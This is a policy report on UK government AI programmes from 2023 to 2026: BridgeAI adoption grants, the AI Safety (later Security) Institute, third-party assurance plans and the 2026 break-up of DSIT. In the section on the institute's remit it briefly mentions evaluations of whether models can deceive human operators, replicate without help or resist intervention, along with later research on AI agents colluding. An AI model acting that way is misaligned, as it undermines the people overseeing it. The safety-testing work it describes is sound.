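# Innovate UK's AI adoption funding and the UK's frontier AI safety agenda

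## Two programmes begun in 2023: BridgeAI and the AI Safety Institute

In 2023 the British government started two efforts on artificial intelligence (AI), each with £100 million. Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, gives businesses grants and advice so that more of them use AI. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, studies severe risks from the most capable models. Until July 2026 both efforts came under one ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

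Most of Innovate UK's AI money goes to everyday AI, meaning systems with a defined use in a business or public service, such as screening CVs or planning deliveries. AISI works mainly on advanced, or frontier, AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models and their successors. The two overlap, since many businesses now build everyday tools on general-purpose models. It is less clear whether money spent on making the tools trustworthy also reduces the risks from the models.

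### Innovate UK and its competitions

Innovate UK is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that also includes the country's seven research councils. DSIT sponsored UKRI, so ministers set its budget and broad priorities, while UKRI and its member bodies chose what to fund.

Innovate UK spends much of its money through competitions. It announces a fixed sum, a theme, a deadline and who may apply. Applicants describe a project and its costs, and the agency awards grants to the highest-ranked bids. A competition from spring 2023 is typical. Small and medium-sized firms in four sectors could bid for a share of up to £5 million, according to the Hartree Centre's *Innovate UK Launches £100 Million AI Fund for UK Business*. Each firm had to pick a business problem, team up with an AI developer or an academic organisation, and show how AI would raise productivity. Winners could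 receive up to £50,000 for a project of four to six months.

The projects are mostly modest and practical. In January 2025 ministers announced 120 of them, which would share £7 million. Examples in the UK government's *Government puts AI to work for bakers, road workers and more* include sales forecasts meant to help a bakery waste less bread, a tool that predicts potholes, and a model that predicts where mould will grow in buildings.

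In Innovate UK's *BridgeAI Innovation Exchange*, a competition worth up to £200,000, established organisations set problems and AI firms bid to solve them. One organisation, a construction company, wanted software to spot defects where its crews had dug up and refilled streets.

### BridgeAI

All these competitions belonged to BridgeAI, which Innovate UK launched on 26 April 2023 to spread AI among businesses that used little of it. The £100 million came from Innovate UK's core budget and from the Technology Missions Fund, a £320 million UKRI fund for AI, quantum computing and two other fields. UKRI says £35 million came from the core budget, which would leave about £65 million from the fund.

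Innovate UK chose four sectors that it judged had much to gain from AI but had so far adopted little: agriculture and food processing, construction, transport and logistics, and the creative industries. Some figures in *Bridging the AI divide* (2024), the programme's first annual report, support this judgement for agriculture and transport. An hour's work in agriculture produced £16, against a national average of £38. In transport, output per hour had fallen by as much as a quarter since 2011, and 89% of businesses said that AI use was not applicable to them. The judgement fits the other two sectors less well. Construction had a poor productivity record, but 13% of its companies had adopted AI, just below the national figure of 15%. The creative industries were growing at 6.9% a year, compared with 1.2% for the wider economy, so the case for including them rested only on low use, with 92%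 of arts, entertainment and recreation businesses saying that AI did not apply to them.

Money was only one of the obstacles. Firms also lacked good data, skills, computing power and confidence in the technology, and four partners offered help with these:

- Digital Catapult, a technology centre in the Innovate UK network, ran accelerators in which start-ups built products for established companies.
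- The Hartree Centre, a public supercomputing centre, gave firms vouchers worth up to £15,000, enough for as many as 31 days of its specialists' time.
- The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, supplied scientific advisers for up to 16 hours per firm.
- BSI, the British Standards Institution, taught small firms to use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation.

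BSI's courses touch on AI assurance, the government's term for measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. For example, an auditor could test an employer's CV-screening software by feeding it pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, counting how often it rejects applicants of each sex, and reporting the result to the employer. If the auditor's firm neither built the software nor uses it, this is third-party assurance. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 can likewise ask an outside body to certify that it manages its AI systems properly.

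Innovate UK also ran two early rounds of grants called "Accelerating trustworthy AI". They offered up to £21 million in total, out of roughly £58 million for the first four rounds. Their stated purpose was to speed up the adoption of trusted and responsible AI by removing bottlenecks in development and deployment, although the title could suggest a safety programme. Innovate UK treated trust mainly as something customers need before they will buy.

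### What the programme's results amount to

By the end of 2025 Innovate UK and its partners had supported more than 5,000 organisations and allocated £74.6 million in grants, and participants had completed over 1,700 courses, according to Innovate UK's third annual report, *Bridging the AI divide* (2026). Only 824 organisations shared in the grants, so most of the 5,000 received lighter support, such as training or advice. The report's summary puts the number of AI projects funded at more than 820, but its chapter on grants lists 417 projects and 824 organisations. The summary's figure probably counts organisations.

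Nearly all the growth in the last year was of the lighter kind. In July 2025 the totals were 3,400 organisations and £73.8 million in grants, according to Innovate UK's *BridgeAI priming the UK to seize AI opportunity* (2025). Over the following months the number of organisations rose by about 1,600 and the grants by less than £1 million.

There appears to be no published independent evaluation of whether BridgeAI changed how many firms use AI or how safely they use it. Digital Catapult, itself a delivery partner, wrote the annual reports, and the outcomes in them are based largely on what participants said. For example, 60–70% of voucher recipients reported lower costs, higher productivity or better efficiency. These answers are useful, but firms that apply for help with AI are more likely than others to adopt it anyway, and nobody has published a comparison with similar firms that did not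 receive it. National adoption rose from 15% of businesses in September 2024 to over 20% in June 2025, but BridgeAI cannot account for much of that rise because it reached 5,000 organisations in a country with several million businesses.

There is even less evidence on safety. The headline totals include no count of errors, unfair decisions or accidents. UK Shared Business Services' *Creative Industries AI training and Support*, a 2024 request for bids to run one BridgeAI course, lists the results the supplier was expected to track, from attendance and self-reported confidence to new AI products and new hires in AI roles. It does not include whether the products work safely. The closest figure in the annual report is the 171 small firms that BSI trained in management standards, which measures teaching rather than safety.

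An outside evaluation of the wider Technology Missions Fund is under way. The award notice on Contracts Finder (2024), the government's procurement site, gives an end date of 31 March 2027, and UK Shared Business Services' *PS23300* (2024) names the evaluator as RSM UK Consulting, for £241,000. The evaluation covers the impact of the whole fund, across four technologies, so it may or may not yield a separate verdict on BridgeAI. The government expanded BridgeAI in 2026 without waiting for the results. Findings have come more quickly for a much smaller scheme for training staff in AI. In January 2026 DSIT published its *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026), which presents the first findings from the research company Ipsos.

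### From regulating uses to testing models

A firm that builds a tool with a BridgeAI grant has to follow the rules that already govern its line of business, because the government chose point-of-use regulation in a 2023 white paper. Under this approach, existing sector regulators oversee most AI where it is used. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, for example, the Financial Conduct Authority oversees that use as it does the rest of the bank's lending. The UK has no general regulator or licence for AI.

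The approach suits a system with one known use. A general-purpose model that can write software, discuss chemistry and draft letters has no single point of use, and some of its dangers may exist before any business applies it. The government began building a separate capacity for such models in the same month it launched BridgeAI.

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. The taskforce's stated purpose was at first similar to BridgeAI's. In a statement to the UK Parliament that September, ministers said they had set it up to help the country "adopt the next generation of safe AI". Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June and reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. According to the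 UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the taskforce was modelled on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce, with its speed and delegated authority.

On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, to stress its work on risk. In its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), Hogarth argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests for dangerous capabilities, since AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". The state was poorly placed to do this when Hogarth arrived, because DSIT employed only one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of combined experience, and Hogarth (2023) reported that it had 150 by the end of October. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the taskforce deep access to their models. This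 work was preparation for an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

### The objection to the summit

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. Connected by Data, a campaign group, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. The signatories complained that big technology companies dominated a closed event, that it excluded the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that its agenda was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* quotes their examples of harms already happening, which include "being fired from your job by algorithm" and being treated unfairly in a loan application because of one's identity or postcode.

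One signatory was Tabitha Goldstaub, former chair of the government's AI Council, who six months earlier had welcomed BridgeAI as help for industries that are often left behind. So not all the signatories were hostile to AI or to the government's plans for it. The CBI (2023), the employers' organisation, had a related worry. It welcomed Sunak's plans but asked ministers to balance leadership on "frontier" questions with support for adoption and for governance that would take effect immediately.

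The government seems not to have answered the letter directly. Sunak had given his reasons in a speech on 26 October, saying that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk at present, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if it materialised. He also declined to rush into legislation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. This is a fair argument for studying catastrophic risk, but it does not justify leaving out people whom an algorithm has already sacked, which was the letter's complaint. The government had a slightly stronger defence on attendance, since the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the official summary of the first day's discussions, lists civil society and academia among the participants. The letter had already acknowledged some involvement, but called it selective and limited. The government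 had not ignored bias altogether either, having opened the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a small grant competition on the subject, two weeks before the summit.

At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety. Eleven countries and the leading AI companies also agreed to work together on safety tests, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

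### What the AI Safety Institute was for

The government used the occasion to turn the taskforce into a permanent body. DSIT's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave AISI three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out and encourage basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. An evaluation here is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards work.

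The paper set out four areas for the first evaluations. One was dual-use capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or make a chemical or biological weapon. Another was the security of the systems, including how easily an attacker could get round their safeguards. The most speculative was loss of control, when people can no longer effectively constrain an AI system. AISI would look for the ability to deceive human operators, replicate without help, or adapt when people try to intervene.

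The remaining area, societal impacts, covered much of what the letter's signatories cared about: biased outputs, discrimination, invasions of privacy, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions. For this work AISI planned to draw on the Alan Turing Institute, which was also a BridgeAI partner, and on Responsible AI UK, a research programme with money from the same Technology Missions Fund. AISI's scope also included narrow systems, built for one task, if they had a high potential for harm, so in principle it could have examined some everyday AI. The objection to the summit therefore applies less well to the institute's founding remit, although making societal impacts a priority did not guarantee staff or money for that work.

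AISI was not a regulator and had no say over whether a company released a model. Companies gave it access to their systems voluntarily. It would not declare any system safe, partly because its founders accepted that tests may miss what a model can do and may fail to prove that safeguards work. A BridgeAI grantee who built a product on a model that AISI had tested therefore could not cite the test as certification that the model was safe.

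AISI's funding looked more secure than BridgeAI's. The Technology Missions Fund's budget covered three financial years, ending in March 2025. AISI was promised the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, if it could show a continuing need.

The founding paper also divided up the taskforce's mission. AISI took on safety research and evaluation, while policy officials in DSIT kept the work of finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capabilities. The government still expected safety work to support growth, reasoning that more people in Britain would adopt advanced AI if it were safer. Innovate UK's reasoning about trust was similar. The paper also gave private assurance firms a role in this, and promised that AISI would support and work with them rather than compete with them.

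## 2024 and 2025: assurance becomes part of the growth plan

Three months after the Bletchley summit, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee also told the government that its view of AI safety was too narrow, though the committee wanted a different remedy from the campaigners who had written to Sunak. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the committee's report, examined the text-generating models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The committee supported the government's approach overall but thought it had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety", as quoted in *UK regulation of AI and large language models* (2024), a bulletin from the law firm Lewis Silkin.

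The committee wanted ministers to promote the opportunities and deal with near-term security and societal risks. It warned that Britain would otherwise fall behind its competitors and come to depend on overseas technology firms, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI* quotes the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, who did not want the country to miss out because of "caution for far-off and improbable risks". The peers agreed with the campaigners that nearer risks deserved more attention, but they worried at least as much about lost growth.

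Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, did not concede the point. She agreed in April 2024 that large language models would bring great change (Donelan, 2024), and in a second letter on 16 May she described the government's strategy as balanced. Stowell was still unhappy, but by then mostly about copyright and competition. She accused ministers of "reticence to take meaningful action", according to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*.

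Labour won the general election in July 2024, and its ministers moved much closer to the committee's position than Donelan had. They also promised binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Sunak had declined to rush into such requirements.

### Assurance as an industry

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, wanted businesses and public services to adopt AI faster, and he presented assurance as a way to give them the confidence to do so. He also saw assurance as an industry in its own right. In his foreword to DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, published on 6 November 2024, he noted that cyber security assurance was already worth nearly £4 billion to the economy.

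The department had commissioned the first survey of the British market from the consultancy Frontier Economics, which estimated that 524 firms sold AI assurance goods or services. They employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is roughly the value of what firms produce minus the cost of what they buy in. But 225 of the firms are AI developers and 33 mainly use AI. That leaves at most about 266 that could plausibly act as independent checkers, of which 182 are diversified firms and only 84 specialise in assurance. The specialists are mostly very small, and they accounted for £360 million of the gross value added.

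DSIT attributed the large share of developers to their ability to see how their own models work, whereas outsiders often cannot get access to them. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive.

Many businesses did not know what to ask for either. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders, only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing rules. Almost all (98%) had heard of risk assessments, compared with 62% for bias audits and 35% for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teaming was among the least familiar techniques, although it is the closest to AISI's work and one of the main ways to test the safeguards of advanced models.

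DSIT promised an online platform with guidance and tools, including a free self-assessment based partly on ISO/IEC 42001. It also promised a guide to the field's confusing terminology and, by the end of 2024, a roadmap for third-party assurance. It said its officials would work with AISI on new assurance techniques, and that AISI would get more money for a grant programme it had just opened.

### The Systemic Safety Grants

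Systemic AI safety means protecting society and its infrastructure from the risks of deploying AI. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a guide for applicants, contrasts it with model safety, which means making the models themselves less dangerous. If a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes, someone working on model safety might try to stop the model from inventing drug doses, while someone working on systemic safety might study how staff notice an invented dose before it reaches a patient.

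AISI had announced the grants at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, with a total budget of £8.5 million. The first phase opened on 15 October and offered £4 million, in awards of up to £200,000. Although this was a safety institute's research programme, Kyle began his comment in the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* by saying that his focus was "speeding up the adoption of AI". He then argued that adoption depended on public trust, which the research would help to earn.

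Innovate UK was a partner in the programme, but its role was mainly administrative. It and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) ran the peer review and handled the awards on AISI's behalf, while AISI made the final choice of winners. AISI and EPSRC staff, rather than Innovate UK's, were to stay in regular contact with the winners. The arrangement let AISI use an established system for assessing bids and paying businesses, but it is weak evidence that Innovate UK had taken on a safety mission of its own.

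The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 300 applications. Over 150 outside reviewers cut them to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI picked 20, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. Universities led 17 of the winning projects. Some projects dealt with the behaviour of advanced systems, such as whether AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps) might collude without being designed to. Others were closer to everyday uses of AI. Newton's Tree, a company, won a grant for work on overseeing language models in clinics, and scientists at the Health and Safety Executive won one for work on AI in high-hazard industries. AISI was therefore funding research on AI at the point of use, an area that ministers had otherwise left to sector regulators.

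According to the UK government, AISI later led a separate £5 million Challenge Fund for research on preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure, again with grants of up to £200,000. It is unclear whether any of the £4.5 million left over from the first phase went into it.

### The Action Plan and the government's promises

On 13 January 2025 the government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (DSIT, 2025), which Kyle had commissioned from the technology investor Matt Clifford. Most of its 50 recommendations concern computing power, data, skills and public services. Six deal with AISI, regulators and assurance, and Clifford presented all six as ways to support growth. He argued that good regulation and assurance could make adoption faster as well as safer, and gave the example of financial technology, where start-ups had benefited from supervised trials of new products,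 known as regulatory sandboxes.

Clifford wanted the government to keep expanding AISI and to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models. He wrote that any new rules should preserve the trust and collaboration AISI had built. This limited the government's options, because a badly designed law could have ended AISI's voluntary access to companies' models.

Clifford was tougher on the sector regulators. He recommended that departments fund them to hire AI expertise but also tell them to enable innovation, and that each regulator report every year on how it had done so. He suggested measuring how long regulators took to publish guidance and decide on licences, and how much they spent on AI work. A regulator could do well on all of these measures while approving products that harm people. He also suggested that, if the regulators remained too cautious, a central body might license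 trials that override their rules and take on the liability itself.

He recommended significant investment in new assurance tools, partly through a larger Systemic Safety Grants programme. He also wanted government-backed tools to check whether AI systems perform as their makers claim.

In DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), the government accepted all six recommendations, though several of its commitments were tentative. For example, it would "seek to prioritise" extra money for the Systemic Safety Grants and ask departments to assess what their regulators needed. Its firmest commitments concerned AISI. It said it intended to make the institute a statutory body and would consult on legislation to protect people from critical risks posed by the next generation of the most powerful models. It gave spring 2025 as the date.

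Parliament creates a statutory body by passing a law. AISI was a unit inside DSIT, so ministers could rename, move or close it without Parliament. Statutory status would have made this harder, but it would not by itself have let AISI demand anything from an AI company.

An MP asked about such powers in July 2025, after the spring deadline had passed. Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, did not answer directly. She replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention the institute (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

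The government did more on funding and assurance. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes an additional £120 million for AISI. By March 2026 ministers had also set up a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, the national institute for measurement standards. The AI Growth Lab, a cross-economy sandbox that resembles Clifford's ideas for regulators, was still a plan. *New Businesses* (Lloyd, 2026), a written answer for the government in the Lords, described what it "will" do.

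### A new name for the institute

On 14 February 2025, a month after the Action Plan came out, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He explained the change ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, and in a statement to Parliament.

The institute kept most of its original agenda. It would keep studying how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and a new team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle (2025) also told it to test models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly. His letter kept the idea of "loss of control" without using the phrase. He wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the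 government could not ignore this.

He was equally clear that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In his parliamentary statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) defended this as continuity, saying that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is hard to reconcile with AISI's founding remit, which had included bias and discrimination. Kyle may have been right about how staff spent their time, but the institute's formal remit had narrowed.

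Kyle's other defence was that DSIT was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its assurance work and the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The Challenge was a weak substitute because it had awarded just over £500,000 to four teams developing ways to audit AI for bias, and it finished in March 2025, a month after the letter. The assurance work was mostly about building a market.

AISI still funded some work on social questions. The 20 Systemic Safety Grants it announced under its new name included projects on workplace risks, disinformation and privacy.

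The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that is often critical of the technology industry, objected to the change on different grounds. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), was concerned about AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She argued that frontier models have security flaws, and that if military users trained them on sensitive data, adversaries might extract it. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would give such systems official approval too early, and she called for evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry.

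AISI could partly answer the fear of premature approval, since it had said from the start that it would not declare any system safe. The demand for independence was harder to meet. Kyle presented partnerships with AI companies as a strength because they allowed the government to run well-informed tests, and without the companies' cooperation AISI would have had much less to test. But an evaluator that relies on voluntary access has a reason to avoid offending the companies that grant it.

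### The roadmap for third-party assurance

DSIT published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* on 3 September 2025, eight months after its own deadline. The foreword repeats the figures of 524 firms and £1.01 billion, but the introduction gives a figure of 161 "UK-based assurance firms" and cites the same 2024 research. DSIT did not explain the difference, but the smaller number may exclude foreign companies or those that sell assurance as a sideline.

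The forecast had also changed. In 2024 DSIT had expected the market to reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at the previous five years' rate of about 18% a year. In *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance*, Clark told Parliament that the market could be worth as much as £18.8 billion by then. That would take growth of about 30% a year for 11 years and assumes that the country overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption, so the figure is better read as an ambition than as a prediction.

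DSIT identified four barriers in the assurance market itself:

- Customers could not easily tell good services from bad ones. Technical standards were unfinished, and none of the existing certificates in AI assurance came from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.
- Assurance firms struggled to find staff who understood machine learning, law and governance together, and no one had settled which combination of skills the job requires.
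- Clients were reluctant to share training data, models or internal documents with an outside firm, because of commercial secrecy or security.
- Firms had little incentive to invest in new testing methods, and few places in which to develop them with AI companies.

To improve quality, the department considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes firms use (such as bias audits), or accrediting whole firms. It decided to start with the professionals.

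Its main objection to process certification was that certification was premature. Best practice was still changing, so a certificate might imply a consensus that did not exist and make it harder for firms to update their methods. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for security products, certification takes six months to a year on average. Accrediting firms posed a similar problem because it requires standards to assess them against, and the services on sale varied too much for one general set of requirements. UKAS was running a pilot for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, but this covered only a small part of the field.

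These are sensible reasons for delay, but they count against professionalisation too. If nobody agrees on how to audit an AI system, it is difficult to say what a qualified auditor should know. DSIT partly accepted this, calling it premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately. It planned instead to convene a consortium to spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information that assurance firms need from clients. Certification of individuals would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. This is a cheap way to begin, and the UK Cyber Security Council offered a model for it. However, the plan does nothing immediate to help auditors, however well qualified, when a developer refuses them access to a model.

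### The AI Assurance Innovation Fund

The roadmap's only new grant money was £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund, about 20 times what the Fairness Innovation Challenge had awarded. The new fund was instead meant to support new ways of finding and addressing the risks of "high-capability AI systems". DSIT explained that AI able to match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks looked increasingly likely to arrive soon, and that existing assurance methods would not be enough for it.

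This meant the assurance programme overlapped with AISI's work. DSIT said that AISI concentrated on security risks from advanced AI and on evaluations by developers, whereas the fund would cover everyone involved in supplying and using a system. For example, a bank that builds a customer-service agent on another company's frontier model might need a tool to check the combined system after each model update. The fund might also pay for trials at the government's AI Adoption Hubs, so its purpose was to support adoption as well as assurance. DSIT did not say how it would divide £11 million between the two.

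Applications for the first round were due to open in spring 2026. On 10 March, in another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) listed "establishing" the fund among the government's current actions and said it was for the most capable AI systems. A week earlier, when a peer asked specifically about support for innovation in assurance, Lloyd mentioned the measurement centre and the AI Growth Lab but not the fund.

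The latest public record of the fund appears to be the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in an international policy database that an analyst updated on 28 July. The entry lists the fund as active and describes a planned focus on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy. This is weak evidence that the fund was operating, because the analyst gave its starting year as 2023, two years before DSIT announced it, and wrote about the grants in the future tense. The entry also names no delivery body, call for applications or funded project.

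None of these details seems to be public as of early December 2026, though a round may have opened without attracting notice. DSIT did not say in the roadmap who would run the fund, and ministers broke up the department in July. Innovate UK would be an obvious candidate because it helped to run the Systemic Safety Grants, but there is no sign that ministers have chosen it.

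## 2026: more money for adoption, and the institute moves to the Cabinet Office

In January 2026, a year after the Action Plan came out, ministers reported that they had met their commitments on 38 of its 50 recommendations. This is a count of promises kept, not results, and some of the promises had been tentative. In the same progress report, DSIT gave AISI's budget as £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets several years ahead. AISI had tested 30 frontier models and employed over 100 technical staff, some of whom had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. DSIT did not mention the previous year's promises to make AISI a statutory body and to consult on a law for the most powerful models.

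Sector regulators got less funding than AISI. DSIT named two funds, together worth £12.5 million, that would help them build expertise in AI. The comparison is only rough because regulators also have their own budgets.

For businesses, DSIT repeated a plan from the autumn 2025 Budget to expand BridgeAI, but did not say how much it would spend. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as technology secretary, wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country and presented the expansion as one way to do this.

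### MPs question the voluntary approach

On 20 May Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Commons that, to make sure AI was developed responsibly, the government was building expertise in AISI, developing a wider assurance sector, and ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use", according to the Hansard text on Westminster Brief.

MPs mostly asked about the voluntary commitments. One asked whether voluntary commitments through AISI were enough, given warnings that advanced AI could be as dangerous as nuclear or biological threats. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, said that AISI's pre-release testing of models had not stopped Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the approach. Narayan replied that some of the images were already illegal, that the government would enforce the law, and that it was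 still discussing further policy.

Dodds's example shows a gap between the measures Narayan listed. AISI has no power to stop a release, and the laws he cited apply mainly after someone has made or shared an illegal image. An outside auditor could have tested Grok's safeguards beforehand, but only if xAI had agreed, and xAI could have ignored the results.

The Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked where the government's AI Bill was. Narayan replied that ministers had delivered 75% of the Action Plan. This did not answer the question, because ministers could complete most of the Plan without passing a law on frontier models.

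### The AI Adoption Summit

At the AI Adoption Summit in London on 8 June, ministers announced more than £200 million to help businesses and workers use AI. Of this, £100 million was for the planned expansion of BridgeAI, according to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. A further £53 million was for new initiatives, such as extending a scheme that Barnsley had pioneered for spreading AI through a town. Ministers also included £5 million for each AI Growth Zone, an area where the government is trying to speed up the building of data centres, but DSIT had already promised that money in January.

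It was not entirely clear how much BridgeAI was growing. The press release said that the government was expanding the scheme "with £100m", but Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, said it was expanding "to £100m". BridgeAI had started with £100 million in 2023, so taken literally, her words might mean it was not growing at all. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) makes it likelier that the £100 million is new money, because it refers to a £100 million fund from which businesses will be able to apply for grants.

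Many of the early grants paid for short feasibility studies. Under the new scheme, a British AI company and a business that wants to use its product will apply together for money to test the product in live operations. For example, a manufacturer might use a start-up's software to schedule maintenance for the machines on a working production line.

The choice of sectors has changed even more. Innovate UK originally picked sectors that used little AI, but it will now focus on the eight in the government's industrial strategy, which include financial services, life sciences and advanced manufacturing. According to the government's paper, adoption in these sectors is already above the average for the economy. Of BridgeAI's original four sectors, only the creative industries are among the eight. Ministers reasoned that the eight have the most potential for growth and could lose ground to foreign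 competitors if they adopt AI slowly. This may be a good way to raise productivity, but it largely abandons the programme's original purpose.

Ministers did not set aside a separate sum for assurance. The press release promised "support on skills, AI assurance and practical help" alongside the expansion, but did not make clear whether that support would come out of the £100 million. Kendall also pointed to the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which DSIT had announced nine months earlier. None of the June announcements required firms to get an independent check of a product before testing it in live operations, although Innovate UK could still add that condition when it opens the competitions. The condition would be more useful now than in 2023, because a faulty tool in live use can harm workers or customers, whereas a failed feasibility study mostly wastes money.

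The summit produced the consortium that DSIT had promised in its assurance roadmap. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it. The trade association techUK leads its industry advisory group, which represents companies that build, buy and use AI. The consortium's first-year tasks are the ones in the roadmap, and the government did not announce a budget for them.

The evidence in the government's paper suggests that other obstacles to AI adoption are more common than a lack of trust, although Kendall called trust "absolutely critical to adoption". In DSIT's research, 71% of firms cited the lack of an identified use for AI as a barrier, and 60% cited limited skills. Ethical concerns, high costs and unclear regulation also held firms back. Better assurance could help with some of these barriers, especially in heavily regulated industries, but it will do little for firms that have not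 found a use for AI.

The government also launched a first version of the AI Growth Lab, the regulatory sandbox, which was still a plan in March. It started with legal services, where regulators would advise firms on how existing rules apply to their products. According to techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026), firms might use it to test tools that let conveyancers check the documents for a house sale in minutes rather than hours. Kendall said ministers would legislate for the full version, which would cover the whole economy and is meant for products that current rules hinder.

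techUK welcomed the package but warned that "delivery is the real test". Its view is not wholly independent, because it is a delivery partner in the consortium, though this also gives it a reason to want the work done. Six weeks later the government broke up the department that was supposed to oversee most of the delivery.

### The break-up of DSIT

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, reorganised Whitehall in July. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet from 22 July, gives the main moves:

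- AISI, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector went to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the government's work.
- The Department for Business and Trade became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), with a remit running from basic research to the growth of innovative firms.
- The culture department, again called the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), took on telecoms, online safety, misinformation and the Government Digital Service.

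Burnham also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, with a prime ministerial adviser, to drive overall strategy.

The fact sheet does not mention Innovate UK or its parent body, UKRI, but DBIST almost certainly oversees them now, because its new remit covers what they do. There is also some indirect evidence. In September a £15 million competition for connectivity and semiconductor projects opened on the website Innovate UK uses to take applications, and the Innovation Funding Service's *Investor Partnerships* (2026) names DBIST and DCMS as the competition's funders. But a department can fund a competition without overseeing the agency that runs it, as DCMS seems to have done here.

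Responsibility for AI adoption by businesses is less clear. The Cabinet Office sets AI strategy, and its taskforce is supposed to use AI to increase growth, but DBIST supports firms and probably oversees the agency that runs BridgeAI. Most likely, the Cabinet Office sets the direction and DBIST pays for the programmes.

Assurance policy is the hardest to match to a department. It may have followed AISI to the Cabinet Office, since both deal with testing AI, or gone to DBIST as a policy for developing an industry. No public statement seems to settle this, so it is also unclear which department now convenes the assurance consortium and controls the £11 million fund.

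The Treasury and the Cabinet Office have also started a competition for AI start-ups that work on public services, described in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). It is easy to confuse with the BridgeAI expansion, which involves the same sum and also favours British companies, but BridgeAI is mainly for private businesses.

The reorganisation drew questions straight away. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) raised the question of the Government Digital Service's future, which the fact sheet settled a day later. Saran's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (2026) reported that an urgent question in the Lords about the end of DSIT put the new administration under pressure to clarify its funding and strategy for AI and science. The fact sheet assigned responsibility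 for strategy but did not include any budgets.

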